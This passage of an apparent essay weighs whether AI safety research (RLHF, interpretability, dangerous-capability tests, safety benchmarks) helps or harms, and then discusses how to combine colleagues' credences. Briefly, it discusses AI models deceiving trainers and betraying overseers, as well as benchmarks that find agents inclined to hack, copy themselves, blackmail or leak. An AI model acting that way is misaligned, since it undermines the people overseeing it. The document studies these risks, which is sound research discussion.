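Partial understanding of a neural network helps an engineer more than it helps someone checking for deception. An engineer benefits from a single insight into one part of the network. A safety researcher who wants to rule out deception has to be confident that she hasn't missed anything, so she may benefit very little until her understanding is almost complete. Someone who expects interpretability research to stop halfway could therefore think it does more harm than good, even if she agrees that finishing it would be extremely valuable.

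People argue about publishing safety research because a published paper lets university researchers check the result and build on it, but also gives it to every AI company. If a frontier company keeps a finding secret, its own engineers can still use it, so secrecy only partly prevents the work from advancing capabilities. Secrecy also hinders safety research. A reader commenting on *Have we already lost?* (2026) pointed out that most of the worrying behaviour doesn't occur in small models, which makes research outside the big companies harder. The reader added that these companies publish late or not at all, so there is a good chance that somebody already knows about an outsider's important finding.

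*Have we already lost?*, written in early 2026, concludes that none of the ambitious safety agendas of 2024, including the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks in detail, "has really paid off in a massive way". It also treats faster AI progress as bad news for any plan that needs more time. Faster progress is a bigger problem for interpretability than for most safety work, because any boost to capabilities would come soon, while the main safety benefit might come too late.

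The 2026 verdict doesn't contradict Wiblin, who thought several kinds of safety work, including interpretability, were about 60% likely to look good after a few decades. He was judging whether the work helps or harms, while the verdict is about how much it helps. A person could accept both and conclude that interpretability is probably net positive but that a talented researcher should do something else.

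### Testing models for danger

AI developers and outside groups test whether a model can do things that they hope it can't, such as break into a computer system or help somebody make a weapon. METR, one of the outside groups, also measures how long a task models can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it published a graph in which that length grew exponentially.

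These tests can serve as a warning. *Have we already lost?* reports that METR's trend held up or even accelerated over the following year, and concludes from this and other signs that nobody can rule out near-complete automation of coding by 2028. METR's estimate of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models gives the company's critics a figure they could not have worked out themselves.

The tests were also supposed to tell companies when to stop. *Have we already lost?* is by someone who helped to propose policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and now thinks they are unlikely to work. Most companies adopted weaker policies than Anthropic, many of those policies never mention withdrawing a model, and Anthropic has since loosened its own. This removes much of the original case for the tests, although a government could still use them to enforce a law.

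Critics think one harm of testing AI models is that a graph like METR's may excite investors as well as frighten lawmakers, and it gives every company a public number to beat. Defenders can reply that companies already publish plenty of flattering numbers, and that a nonprofit's measurements at least come from somebody who isn't selling the model. They can also cite Christiano's argument about delay, that people who underestimate AI now will react more suddenly later. I know of no study that separates the effect of METR's graph on investment from the effect of the models it measures.

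A similar worry applies to building dangerous behaviour into AIs in order to study it. Christiano recommended training weak AIs in situations that tempt them to turn on their overseers. A reader objected that the experiment would be informative only if the weak AI got its abilities the same way a future lethal AI would, and that searching for such an AI would itself advance capabilities. Christiano replied that researchers need to reproduce only the motive, which they could do with an AI well below human level by creating a situation where it would benefit from betraying its overseers.

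The second harm is false comfort, since a company can pass a test without being safe. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure one version of this problem in *Safetywashing*. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which later organised the statement against Anthropic. They suspected that many safety benchmarks, the standard tests used to score models, mainly measured how capable a model was. If so, a company could do what they called safetywashing, which is to build a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

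They began with a table *B* that had a row for each model and a column for each of a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. After putting the columns on the same scale, they found the weighting of the tests, PC₁, along which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, 0% means the rankings are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

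| Benchmark | What a good score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions, for research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
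| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Doesn't fall back on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just agree with the user | −66.8% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are common measures of how well a model matches human preferences, which is what RLHF trains it to do. Their high correlations support the critics' view that much of what people call progress in alignment is progress in general ability. The last row gives some support to people who worry about what RLHF rewards, since the more capable chat models were more inclined to flatter. But the base models, which hadn't had the chat models' extra training, showed nearly the same pattern.

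Ren and colleagues measured whether more capable models score better on safety tests. They did not measure whether safety research makes models more capable, so their results don't establish a capability externality. A high correlation also doesn't show that the property being tested is unimportant. If more capable models really make fewer dangerous mistakes, people are safer, and a company is wrong only if it credits its safety research for the improvement.

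Their criticism also doesn't apply to tests of dangerous capabilities, which are supposed to track capability. When METR reports a longer time horizon, for example, it isn't presenting the result as evidence of safety.

### Later checks on the benchmarks

All the figures in the table come from 2024 or earlier. Three later studies of newer models broadly agree that the answer depends on the benchmark.

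*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined AI agents are to do unsafe things, such as hacking and copying themselves. Its safety scores correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, so more capable models were hardly any safer.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured general knowledge with two exams, including GPQA, which its creators had hoped would help people learn to supervise AI. Models with higher scores tended to be better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Scores had almost no correlation with resisting attempts to trick the models into giving harmful answers (0.08). When the researchers included more models, the correlation for blackmail and leaks weakened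 to −0.16 (40 models), and the correlation for resisting tricks rose to 0.34 (41 models).

Wang and colleagues also found that a high safety score can mean very little. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges which were unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its alarms are correct. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines those two rates, which gives the program 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower, even though all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

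Another benchmark, AgentHarm, gives an agent harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored safest on it among the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks. It is a small model and had the second-lowest GPQA score of the 18. On R-Judge, it correctly cleared only 4% of the harmless records, the worst result of the group. A buyer who saw only the AgentHarm score might think it was the most trustworthy of these models.

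In the largest of the three studies, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related, positively or negatively, to the capability benchmarks than to one another. For example, one question in the bias benchmark BBQ asks which of a man and a woman who go to the gym together is strong, when the text doesn't say. A biased model will pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests, yet companies releasing a new model often report no other measure of bias.

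Ren and colleagues noticed that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics rose with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave did not. Later studies mostly fit this pattern, but not reliably enough to replace checking each test. Small samples are especially misleading. Among seven models, Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −0.64 between performance on AgentHarm and success at clearing harmless records on R-Judge. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

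### Which of these disagreements could evidence settle?

Experiments could settle some of the disagreements. To find out whether RLHF made ChatGPT saleable, a company could train two chatbots from the same base model with the same amount of human labour, one with RLHF and one with supervised fine-tuning. It could then see which one customers preferred and which one attackers could more easily provoke. Companies could also record which improvements to their models started with a published interpretability paper, and researchers could check whether models that score well on safety tests go on to cause fewer incidents. Studies of benchmarks show that such work is possible, since they have already changed how much a good score on BBQ should reassure anyone.

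It is harder to measure how many weeks ChatGPT took off AI timelines, because nobody can observe how 2022 would have gone without it. Christiano attributed part of his disagreement with Oliver to a persistent difference in how they think about technology. He tends to think that it follows from fundamentals, so that if one company doesn't release a product another soon will, while Oliver thinks chance matters more. Evidence from the history of other technologies might shift either of them, but probably not by much.

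Christiano also says that if training on human judgements could never work for advanced AI, this would be a powerful argument against RLHF, because most of its benefits wouldn't be real. He thinks that experiments can eventually show whether AIs learn to deceive their trainers despite simple precautions, and that the existing arguments can't justify 90% confidence that they will. For now, people who confidently expect opposite results will disagree about RLHF even if they agree about everything that has happened so far.

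Other disagreements would remain even with perfect measurement. Suppose everyone accepted that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by eight weeks. Christiano thinks the later, more abrupt catch-up cancels most of the benefit of slowing down. If "most" meant, for illustration, three quarters, an eight-week delay would be worth only two weeks. Oliver would count the full eight weeks and add the harm from having more companies in the race. An accelerationist would count the eight weeks as a benefit.

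It also matters when the time is lost. Christiano wrote that bringing forward a ChatGPT-style awakening by a week did no major harm, partly because so little work on reducing AI risk was being done each week in 2018. He expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. If he is right, a week lost now matters much more than a week lost in 2018. Someone who accepts his defence of RLHF could therefore still object to a new agenda that speeds up AI by the same amount.

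## What does averaging with one's colleagues recommend?

Imagine a researcher who has weighed the arguments about a safety-focused lab and has a credence of 0.8 that it is net positive. Her colleague has read the same papers and is at 0.2. They have checked that they are judging the same work against the same baseline over the same time span. They have also spent an afternoon explaining their reasons, and neither has moved. The simplest advice is to meet in the middle, at 0.5. (This colleague and the others in the examples about labs and safety projects are imaginary, and the calculations about them come from no published source.)

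The usual basis for averaging is the equal weight view, which gives a peer's judgement as much weight as one's own. It is hard to tell whether two researchers are peers, but suppose for now that each regards the other as one.

### Equal weight

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues that a person's confidence when she disagrees with a friend should depend on what she thought of his judgement before she considered the disputed question. If she thought they would be equally likely to be right in a disagreement, she should be 50% confident that she is right. Her own reasoning may still look sound to her, but that makes no difference, since his looks just as sound to him. Christensen reaches the same verdict on the two diners.

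"Before" needn't mean earlier in time. Someone who made up her mind about Anthropic years before she met her colleague can set that reasoning aside and ask which of them she would then expect to be right. She can also take account of the circumstances, as in Elga's example of a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. Someone who would have been 80% confident of being right if she and this friend disagreed in hot weather should be 80% confident when they do. A researcher could likewise discount a colleague's view because he had only skimmed the papers, but not because he fails to see that the lab is speeding up the race, since that is what they disagree about.

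Elga defends the view by asking what would happen if people gave their own opinions extra weight. Two friends judge a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won, but nobody tells them the results. If one of them is 70% confident that she is right each time they disagree, then after 100 disagreements she will think she was right about 70 times and conclude that she is a much better judge than her friend. Elga thinks this is absurd, because all she has learnt is that they often disagree. He adds that a similar argument rules out giving her own opinion less weight than her friend's.

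Disputes about AI safety are a lot like these races, because people hardly ever learn the results. Two grantmakers might disagree about fifty projects over five years and never learn for certain whether any of them helped. If each favours her own opinion a little every time, each will end up convinced that she is the better grantmaker.

Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* separates two steps that the equal weight view combines: accepting that a peer's belief deserves as much confidence as one's own, and changing one's own belief as a result. A researcher could take only the first step, accepting that her credence of 0.8 is no more trustworthy than her colleague's 0.2 but staying at 0.8. She would then hold a belief she thinks she ought not to hold. Justin treats this as a reason to take the second step too, though he grants that philosophers haven't settled whether evidence about one's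 own reliability should change one's beliefs about the world.

### Lewis's case for modesty

Lewis (2017) argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that, in virtually all cases, a person's own conviction should weigh no more than the opinion of any one of her peers. A researcher with four peers would give her own view a fifth of the weight. Elga also accepts this consequence, holding that someone whose 99 peers have judged a question independently should let their opinions swamp her own.

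Lewis imagines two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who know all of each other's reasons but have different credences that a tree is an oak. Adam's is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. An outsider who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either of them, so he should adopt 0.6. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because they also know that they are peers. The right credence given their shared information shouldn't depend on which of them is forming it.

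He adds that over thousands of trees the outsider would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by leaning towards one of them. One way to check this is to measure error as the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth is 1 for an oak and 0 for anything else. If the tree is an oak, Adam's error is 0.04 and Beatrice's is 0.36, an average of 0.20, while the outsider's is 0.16. If it isn't an oak, their errors average 0.40 and the outsider's is 0.36. In both cases the outsider's error is 0.04 smaller than the average error of someone who picks Adam or Beatrice at random. The outsider still does worse than whichever of them is closer to the truth, so the argument works only while nobody can tell who that is.

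Adam might want to start from 0.6 and then move up a little, since he has looked at the leaves himself and found them convincing. Lewis replies that this would count Adam's view of the leaves twice, because it is already part of his 0.8 and therefore of the 0.6.

Averaging should help more as the number of people grows. When a crowd guesses how many sweets are in a jar, the average is usually closer than nearly all of the individual guesses. If the guesses scatter around the true number, the expected error of the average shrinks with the square root of the crowd's size, so ten people cut it by a factor of about three and a hundred people by ten. This works because high and low guesses partly cancel out. If everyone makes the same mistake, asking more people won't remove it.

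Lewis admits that plain averaging isn't exactly the right rule. He expects a more precise rule to give roughly the same result, and he leaves the details to others.

### Why 0.8 and 0.2 meet at 0.5

The researcher at 0.8 is as confident that the lab is net positive as the researcher at 0.2 is that it isn't. If they are equally likely to be right, the answer has to be 0.5.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, point out that a great many rules for combining two credences into one agree on this case. If a rule treats the two people alike, it returns the same result for (0.8, 0.2) as for (0.2, 0.8). If it also treats a claim and its opposite alike, those two results must add up to 1, so each must be 0.5.

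This argument doesn't work for credences of 0.8 and 0.6. Both people think the lab is probably net positive, so it makes little sense to ask which of them is right, and the equal weight view alone doesn't give a number. Many philosophers assume it means taking the average. In *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Croce describes a couple at 0.8 and 0.4 on whether they spent last year's holiday in Italy, and has them settle on 0.6. But Elga says his view does not in general call for averaging, partly because a person may trust an adviser on one subject and not on another. Easwaran and colleagues think the popularity of examples like 0.8 and 0.2 has misled people into treating equal weight and averaging as the same idea.

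### Three formulas

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. For *n* people with credences p₁ to pₙ,

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The other two rules use odds, which are the credence in a claim divided by the credence in its opposite:

o = p / (1 − p)

A credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 (four to one in favour), and 0.2 is odds of ¼. Odds of o correspond to a credence of o / (1 + o).

The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds together and takes the *n*th root:

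o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The third rule also multiplies the odds but leaves out the root:

o = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ

Easwaran and colleagues call it Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". For two people with credences *p* and *q* it is the same as

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Suppose five colleagues have credences of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 that a lab is net positive. The arithmetic mean is 0.52. Their odds are 4, 7/3, 3/2, 3/7 and 1/4, which multiply to 1.5. The geometric mean of the odds is the fifth root of 1.5, about 1.08, which is also a credence of 0.52. Upco leaves the odds at 1.5, a credence of 0.60, because 0.8 cancels 0.2 and 0.7 cancels 0.3, leaving only the colleague at 0.6.

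| Colleagues' credences | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Upco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.7, 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 0.999, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

The first two rules give similar results as long as nobody is very confident. In the last row, one colleague is almost certain that the lab is net positive and four think it probably isn't. The geometric mean still comes out above 0.5, because odds of 999 to 1 outweigh four people at 0.3. This is right if the confident colleague has seen decisive evidence. If he just tends to give extreme probabilities, the arithmetic mean is better because his answer distorts it less.

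### When agreement should raise confidence

The third row is the strangest, because Upco combines two people's credences of 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.78, which is higher than either. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy and consider it an advantage of their rule.

In an example from Christensen, a doctor works out the dose of a drug and is 0.97 confident in it. She asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out separately, and he arrives at the same dose with a confidence of 0.96. Averaging would lower her confidence to 0.965, even though a second doctor got the same answer. Upco would raise it to above 0.998.

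Upco is a shortcut for a longer calculation. In principle, the researcher should treat a colleague's credence as evidence, estimate how much more likely he would be to report it if the claim were true than if it were false, and multiply her odds by that ratio. Hardly anyone can do this properly, since it requires an opinion in advance about every credence that a colleague might report. Easwaran and colleagues calculate that with only four possible outcomes and two peers who report in steps of 0.1, there are already more than 300,000 combinations to consider. Upco instead assumes that a colleague is *q*/(1 − *q*) times as likely to report *q* if the claim is true as if it is false. For example, a colleague would be nine times as likely to report 0.9 if the lab were net positive as if it were not, and equally likely to report 0.5 either way.

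This shortcut is a good one only if several things are true, and they are doubtful for two researchers at 0.7 and 0.6.

First, multiplying the odds works only if both people started from 0.5. Suppose instead that both would give 0.6 to any lab run by well-meaning people before learning anything else about it. The one at 0.6 has then learnt nothing that favours this lab, so her agreement shouldn't count as support. The correction is to divide the product by the starting odds once for each person after the first. Here that gives (7/3 × 3/2) ÷ 3/2 = 7/3, or a probability of 0.70 rather than 0.78. Without this correction, two people who each gave a fair die a one in six chance of landing on six would reach a combined estimate of one in 26.

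Second, they must have different evidence, or at least have judged the same evidence separately. The two doctors knew the same facts about the patient, but each did the calculation alone. *Updating on the evidence of others (2024)* draws on an earlier result that, for opinions about objective chance, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. Suppose one person has seen six tosses of a bent coin and another has seen four different ones, and both began with no idea how bent it was. With Upco, both would reach the opinion of someone who had seen all ten. If the four tosses were among the six, they would be counting those four twice. Researchers who have read the same posts about the same lab are closer to the second case.

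Third, both must be equally reliable and, as Upco assumes, well calibrated. If people who say 0.7 are right only 60% of the time, multiplying their odds makes the overconfidence worse.

The effect of these assumptions grows with the number of people. If ten jurors who are each 80% reliable all vote the same way, Upco multiplies ten odds of 4 to 1 together, which gives about a million to one. Easwaran and colleagues point out that the result is the same if 1,010 jurors vote one way and 1,000 the other. They think this is correct for independent jurors. It would be far too confident for a poll of 2,010 AI researchers, who talk to one another and read the same things.

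For two researchers at 0.7 and 0.6 who share most of their evidence, I expect the best answer to be nearer 0.65 than 0.78. If they had formed their views separately, from different experience, a higher answer would be reasonable.

Sometimes all three rules give the wrong answer. In an example Lewis borrows from Hal Finney, someone flips two coins out of sight. One person learns that the first coin is heads, and another learns that the second is heads. Each reports a probability of one half that both are heads, and all three rules leave them at one half. But each can work out that the other must have seen heads, since anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero, so the right answer is 1. Similarly, a researcher who knows why her colleague assigns a probability of 0.6 can often do better than any formula.

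### What happens when new evidence arrives

Suppose the researchers at 0.8 and 0.2 both read a report that the lab's rivals have adopted its safety measures. Both think this was four times as likely if the lab is net positive as if it is not. Each should therefore multiply their odds by 4, which raises 0.8 to about 0.94 and 0.2 to 0.5.

It shouldn't matter whether they combine their credences before or after reading the report. If they combine them before, all three rules give 0.5, and reading the report then raises that to 0.80. If they combine them afterwards, the arithmetic mean gives 0.72, the geometric mean of odds gives 0.80, and Upco gives 0.94.

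The arithmetic mean goes wrong because it ignores how well each person predicted the report. She expected the report more than he did, so it should count slightly in favour of her judgement. She ends up with 68% of the weight if they average before reading the report, but only 50% if they average afterwards. Upco goes wrong in the other direction, because it counts a single report twice when two people have read it.

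The arithmetic mean has a well-known difficulty with new evidence. In *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, Jehle and Fitelson conclude more generally that the most obvious versions of the equal weight view are untenable for a Bayesian, someone who revises credences by the rules of probability. The geometric mean of odds avoids the difficulty with new evidence, and it seems the best of the three for colleagues who share most of their evidence, as long as nobody's credence is extreme.

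### Help, harm and no effect

Many safety projects probably make no difference, so a researcher may need three credences rather than one. Suppose she gives a project a 0.30 chance of helping, 0.60 of having no effect and 0.10 of doing harm, while her colleague gives it 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. They want to know how likely the project is to help if it has any effect.

They could average their figures first, which gives 0.175 for help, 0.75 for no effect and 0.075 for harm. The chance of help given some effect is then 0.175 / (0.175 + 0.075) = 0.70. Or they could each calculate that chance from their own figures and then average the results. Hers is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 and his is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.50, so the average is 0.625.

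The two results differ because she thinks the project is four times as likely to matter as he does. When they average the figures first, her opinion about whether the effect would be good gets four times the weight of his, which gives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70. If she is more confident that the project will matter because she knows it better, she may deserve the extra weight. But if she is simply more optimistic about the influence of research, her optimism is no reason to trust her more about whether that influence would be good.

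The choice of method could decide whether a funder approves a borderline grant. Both methods give the project a 0.25 chance of having some effect. A funder who counts a good effect as +1 and a bad one as −1 would value the project at 0.10 under the first method (0.175 − 0.075). Under the second, the chance of help is 0.25 × 0.625, or about 0.156, and the chance of harm is about 0.094, so she would value it at 0.0625.

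The rules based on odds avoid this problem. Her odds of help against harm are 3 and his are 1, so the geometric mean gives 0.63 and Upco gives 0.75, whichever way the researchers do the calculation. But under these rules, the result for one possibility can depend on how people divide their credence among the others. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who each give the second of three possibilities a credence of 1/3. If one gives the three possibilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and the other gives them 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, Upco raises the second to 0.40. If both give 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, Upco lowers it to 0.29. If they were asked only whether the second possibility was true, Upco would lower it to 0.20 in both cases.

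Easwaran and colleagues think that a rule should take the other possibilities into account. People who agree that the first possibility is the most likely have some reason to become more confident in it, which means lowering their total credence in the others. But the example shows how little one can learn from a single credence. Colleagues who want to combine their views of a safety project should exchange all three credences and agree on which question they want to answer before averaging.

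### Counting the same opinion twice

Averaging in stages can also go wrong. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, someone at 0.3 meets a peer at 0.5 and moves to 0.4, then meets a peer at 0.8 and moves to 0.6. She would have ended at 0.525 if she had met them in the opposite order, and at 0.533 if she had met them together. She can avoid the problem by remembering everyone's original number, including her own, and averaging them all again each time.

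She can't do that if her peers tell her numbers that already include other people's opinions. Lewis returns to Adam at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. Beatrice takes his advice and moves to 0.6, but Adam stays where he is. Charlie then looks at the tree and forms an opinion of 0.4. He hears 0.8 from Adam and 0.6 from Beatrice, averages these with his own 0.4 and gets 0.6, whereas the average of the three original opinions is 0.53. Adam's opinion already has half the weight in Beatrice's 0.6, so Charlie has counted Adam one and a half times.

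The error can become much larger in a bigger group. Suppose that five colleagues with opinions of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 announce their credences in that order, and that each one averages her own opinion with all the earlier announcements. They announce 0.80, 0.75, 0.72, 0.64 and 0.62. Someone who averaged the announcements would get 0.71, although the average of the original opinions is 0.52. She would also see that all five thought the lab was probably net positive, and could not tell that two of them had privately thought the opposite.

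If the same five people speak in the reverse order, they announce 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.40, and the average is 0.31. The colleagues have the same evidence and private opinions in both cases, and all of them follow the advice to give their peers equal weight, so whether the group seems to favour the lab depends on the order in which they speak.

Upco, which multiplies odds, has the same weakness. Easwaran and colleagues describe a person with a credence of 0.8 and two peers at 0.6. Upco raises her credence to 0.90. If the two peers have already combined their opinions and each reports 0.69, it rises to 0.95, as though she had consulted four people at 0.6 instead of two.

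Lewis's remedy is for a researcher to keep two credences and say which is which. Her own-lights credence is based on her own reading of the evidence, before she counts other people's opinions, and her all-things-considered credence includes them. The researcher in the first example could say that by her own lights the lab has a 0.8 chance of being net positive, but that all things considered she is at 0.5. Lewis thinks the own-lights credence is usually more helpful to publish, since other people can average it without counting anyone twice. The all-things-considered credence is mostly for her own use.

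If the five colleagues had announced only their own-lights credences, every one of them could have worked out 0.52, whatever the order.

Separate credences also help with an objection to modesty. If everyone adopted the average, nobody would have a reason to examine the evidence, and the group would never find out that it was wrong. Lewis agrees that someone has to examine the evidence. He thinks a researcher can build her own case and argue for it in public while admitting that she is probably mistaken, because a community with many such people has a better chance of finding the truth. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who says he tries to form his views on the economy independently of the consensus, but should carry out the consensus policy if someone made him dictator. A researcher who believes in interpretability could similarly argue from a credence of 0.8 in her papers and use 0.5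 when she decides how to spend somebody else's money.

Lewis suspects that many people can't live like this. It may be hard to spend years on an idea that one expects to fail, and perhaps the people who make discoveries have to be overconfident. If so, he thinks the community should try to limit the harm their overconfidence does rather than celebrate it.

An own-lights credence is also harder to report than it sounds. A researcher can leave out the fact that her colleagues approve of the lab, but she can't so easily leave out their influence on which papers she read and which objections she took seriously. Her own-lights credence may therefore reflect a good deal of their opinion, even when she reports it honestly.

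## Whose disagreement should count, and how much?

Averaging with colleagues makes sense only if they are peers, or close to it. On the strictest definition, epistemic peers have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Hardly any two people who argue about AI labs meet that standard. One may have spent three years inside a company while the other was advising lawmakers, so they have heard different things, trust different people and know different amounts about machine learning. Lougheed (2019) thinks that many, if not most, real disputes are not between strict peers. But under a looser definition, any small difference between two people could explain why they disagree, and each could use it to dismiss the other.

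The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two looser standards. Likelihood peers are equally likely to answer a question correctly, whatever their particular strengths. Conditional peers would also be equally likely to be right if they turned out to disagree. Someone might be very sure that the planet is warming and think Taylor understands the subject as well as she does. She expects Taylor to agree, but if Taylor denied it, she would be over 95% confident that Taylor was wrong. She would therefore regard Taylor as a likelihood peer but not a conditional peer.

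Danny and Janice are peers in both senses. They have taken the same maths classes for years, and when their homework answers differed, each was right 40% of the time and both were wrong the other 20%. When they next disagree, Danny has no reason to favour his own answer.

AI safety researchers seldom have a record like that, and usually can't tell which of two colleagues is the better judge of a lab. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to guessing people's weight. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but someone who can't tell which is heavier should act much as she would if their weights were equal. By the same reasoning, a researcher who doesn't know whether a colleague's judgment is better or worse than her own should treat him as a peer until she has a definite reason not to.

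### Ann and Beth

Elga doesn't think the equal weight view forces people to give up every controversial opinion. He imagines two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They also disagree about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights have an important place in ethics. Ann can set aside her reasoning about abortion and still think Beth is wrong about most of these related questions. She therefore doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion, and Beth can reason the same way about her. Since neither counts the other as a peer, neither has to give the other's opinion equal weight.

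One might object that Ann isn't entitled to assume she is right about the related questions, because Beth disputes those too. Perhaps she should treat the whole cluster as one large question and set aside her views on all of it. Elga replies that Ann would then have no definite opinion about Beth's judgement. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics and film criticism, but whether those talents make someone a good judge of ethics depends on ethical views that Ann has set aside. So the equal weight view gives no verdict on the larger dispute.

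Disputes over whether a lab is net positive also come in clusters. A researcher who supports the lab and a colleague who opposes it will often disagree about how likely extinction is, how soon powerful AI will arrive, and whether rivals would slow down if the lab did. The supporter could count her colleague's views on these three questions as mistakes and discount his opinion of the lab.

Treating informed supporters and critics of labs like Ann and Beth would usually be a mistake, because they have much more in common. Carlsmith joined Anthropic while believing that its technology might destroy humanity's future and that no company has an adequate plan, and many of Anthropic's critics believe the same. Elga accepts that people who differ only on one question and a few closely linked ones may well be peers who should give each other's views significant weight. Ann and Beth are more like a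 safety researcher and someone who thinks the whole danger is imaginary.

Evidence also bears more directly on the related questions about AI than on whether people have souls. Forecasts of AI progress come true or fail within a few years, and we can observe how companies respond when a competitor delays a model. The two researchers probably agree that good forecasters and people who understand the industry are better judges of these questions. So even if they set the whole cluster of questions aside, they can still judge each other by forecasting skill and knowledge of the industry.

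The colleague's three supposed errors may also be a single error. If he thinks AI is very hard to make safe, he will expect extinction to be more likely and a careful lab's methods to fail. If he is wrong about the difficulty, he will be wrong about the other two as well, but the three errors should then count as only one reason to doubt his judgement.

Elga's view still has the awkward result that people defer most to those who already agree with them about related questions. He replies that everyone should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view concerns only how much the mere fact of disagreement should change their opinions. He also thinks following it would make most people defer a good deal more than they do now.

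### The rule against begging the question

Elga asks people to set aside their reasoning about the disputed question because of a principle called Independence. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen says roughly that when a person decides how seriously to take someone else's belief about a question, and so whether to change her own, she should not rely on the reasoning behind her belief about that question. The principle is meant to stop people from arguing, "He thinks the lab does harm, but it does good, so he is wrong and I can ignore him." Anyone could use that argument to dismiss any number of experts.

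The main objection to Independence is that a person's own reasoning is sometimes excellent evidence that the other person is wrong. Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, imagines someone who has just moved into 10 Maple Street. The previous tenant, Adams, never told the post office she was leaving, so Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes Adams still lives there. The new tenant knows that only he and his roommate live there. Lord thinks it is absurd that, under Independence, the tenant can't use that knowledge to decide how seriously to take Priscilla's belief.

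A defender of Independence could say that the tenant may discount Priscilla's opinion because he has more evidence than she does, which is a fact about the two of them rather than about Adams. Lord finds it bizarre that the tenant could mention having more evidence but not say what it is, and compares this to a referee who allows the first claim but blows a whistle when the tenant begins to list the evidence.

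This can easily happen in a dispute about a lab. Suppose a colleague thinks Anthropic is harmful mainly because he believes it still has secret agreements stopping former employees from criticising it. It has dropped those agreements, and if that is part of a researcher's reason for thinking well of the company, a strict reading of Independence stops her from counting his mistake against him. But she can tell him. If he changes his mind, they have less to disagree about. If he knows and still thinks Anthropic is harmful, the remaining disagreement is about how to weigh what they both know, and Independence is much more plausible there.

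Lord considers restricting the principle to people who have the same evidence, but he thinks this still fails. If a student misreads the argument in a passage that he and his professor have both studied, the professor can surely point to the sentences that show the mistake. A narrower version applies only to full peers, who have the same evidence and regard each other as equally reliable. Lord knows of no uncontroversial counterexample to that version, though he argues that it is probably false as well. The narrower version also can't explain what is wrong with a novice dismissing experts, and explaining that was a large part of the original principle's appeal.

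Christensen answers a related charge from the philosopher Thomas Kelly that Independence makes people throw away their original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One person correctly arrives at 0.2, another misreads the evidence and arrives at 0.8, and they compromise on 0.5. Christensen says that the second person has responded properly to the disagreement, but that his final belief isn't fully rational because he misread the evidence. Independence covers only how people should respond to a colleague's disagreement, so following it doesn't guarantee that their final beliefs are rational.

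A useful check on any reason for discounting a colleague is whether one could have given it before knowing which side he would take.

### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

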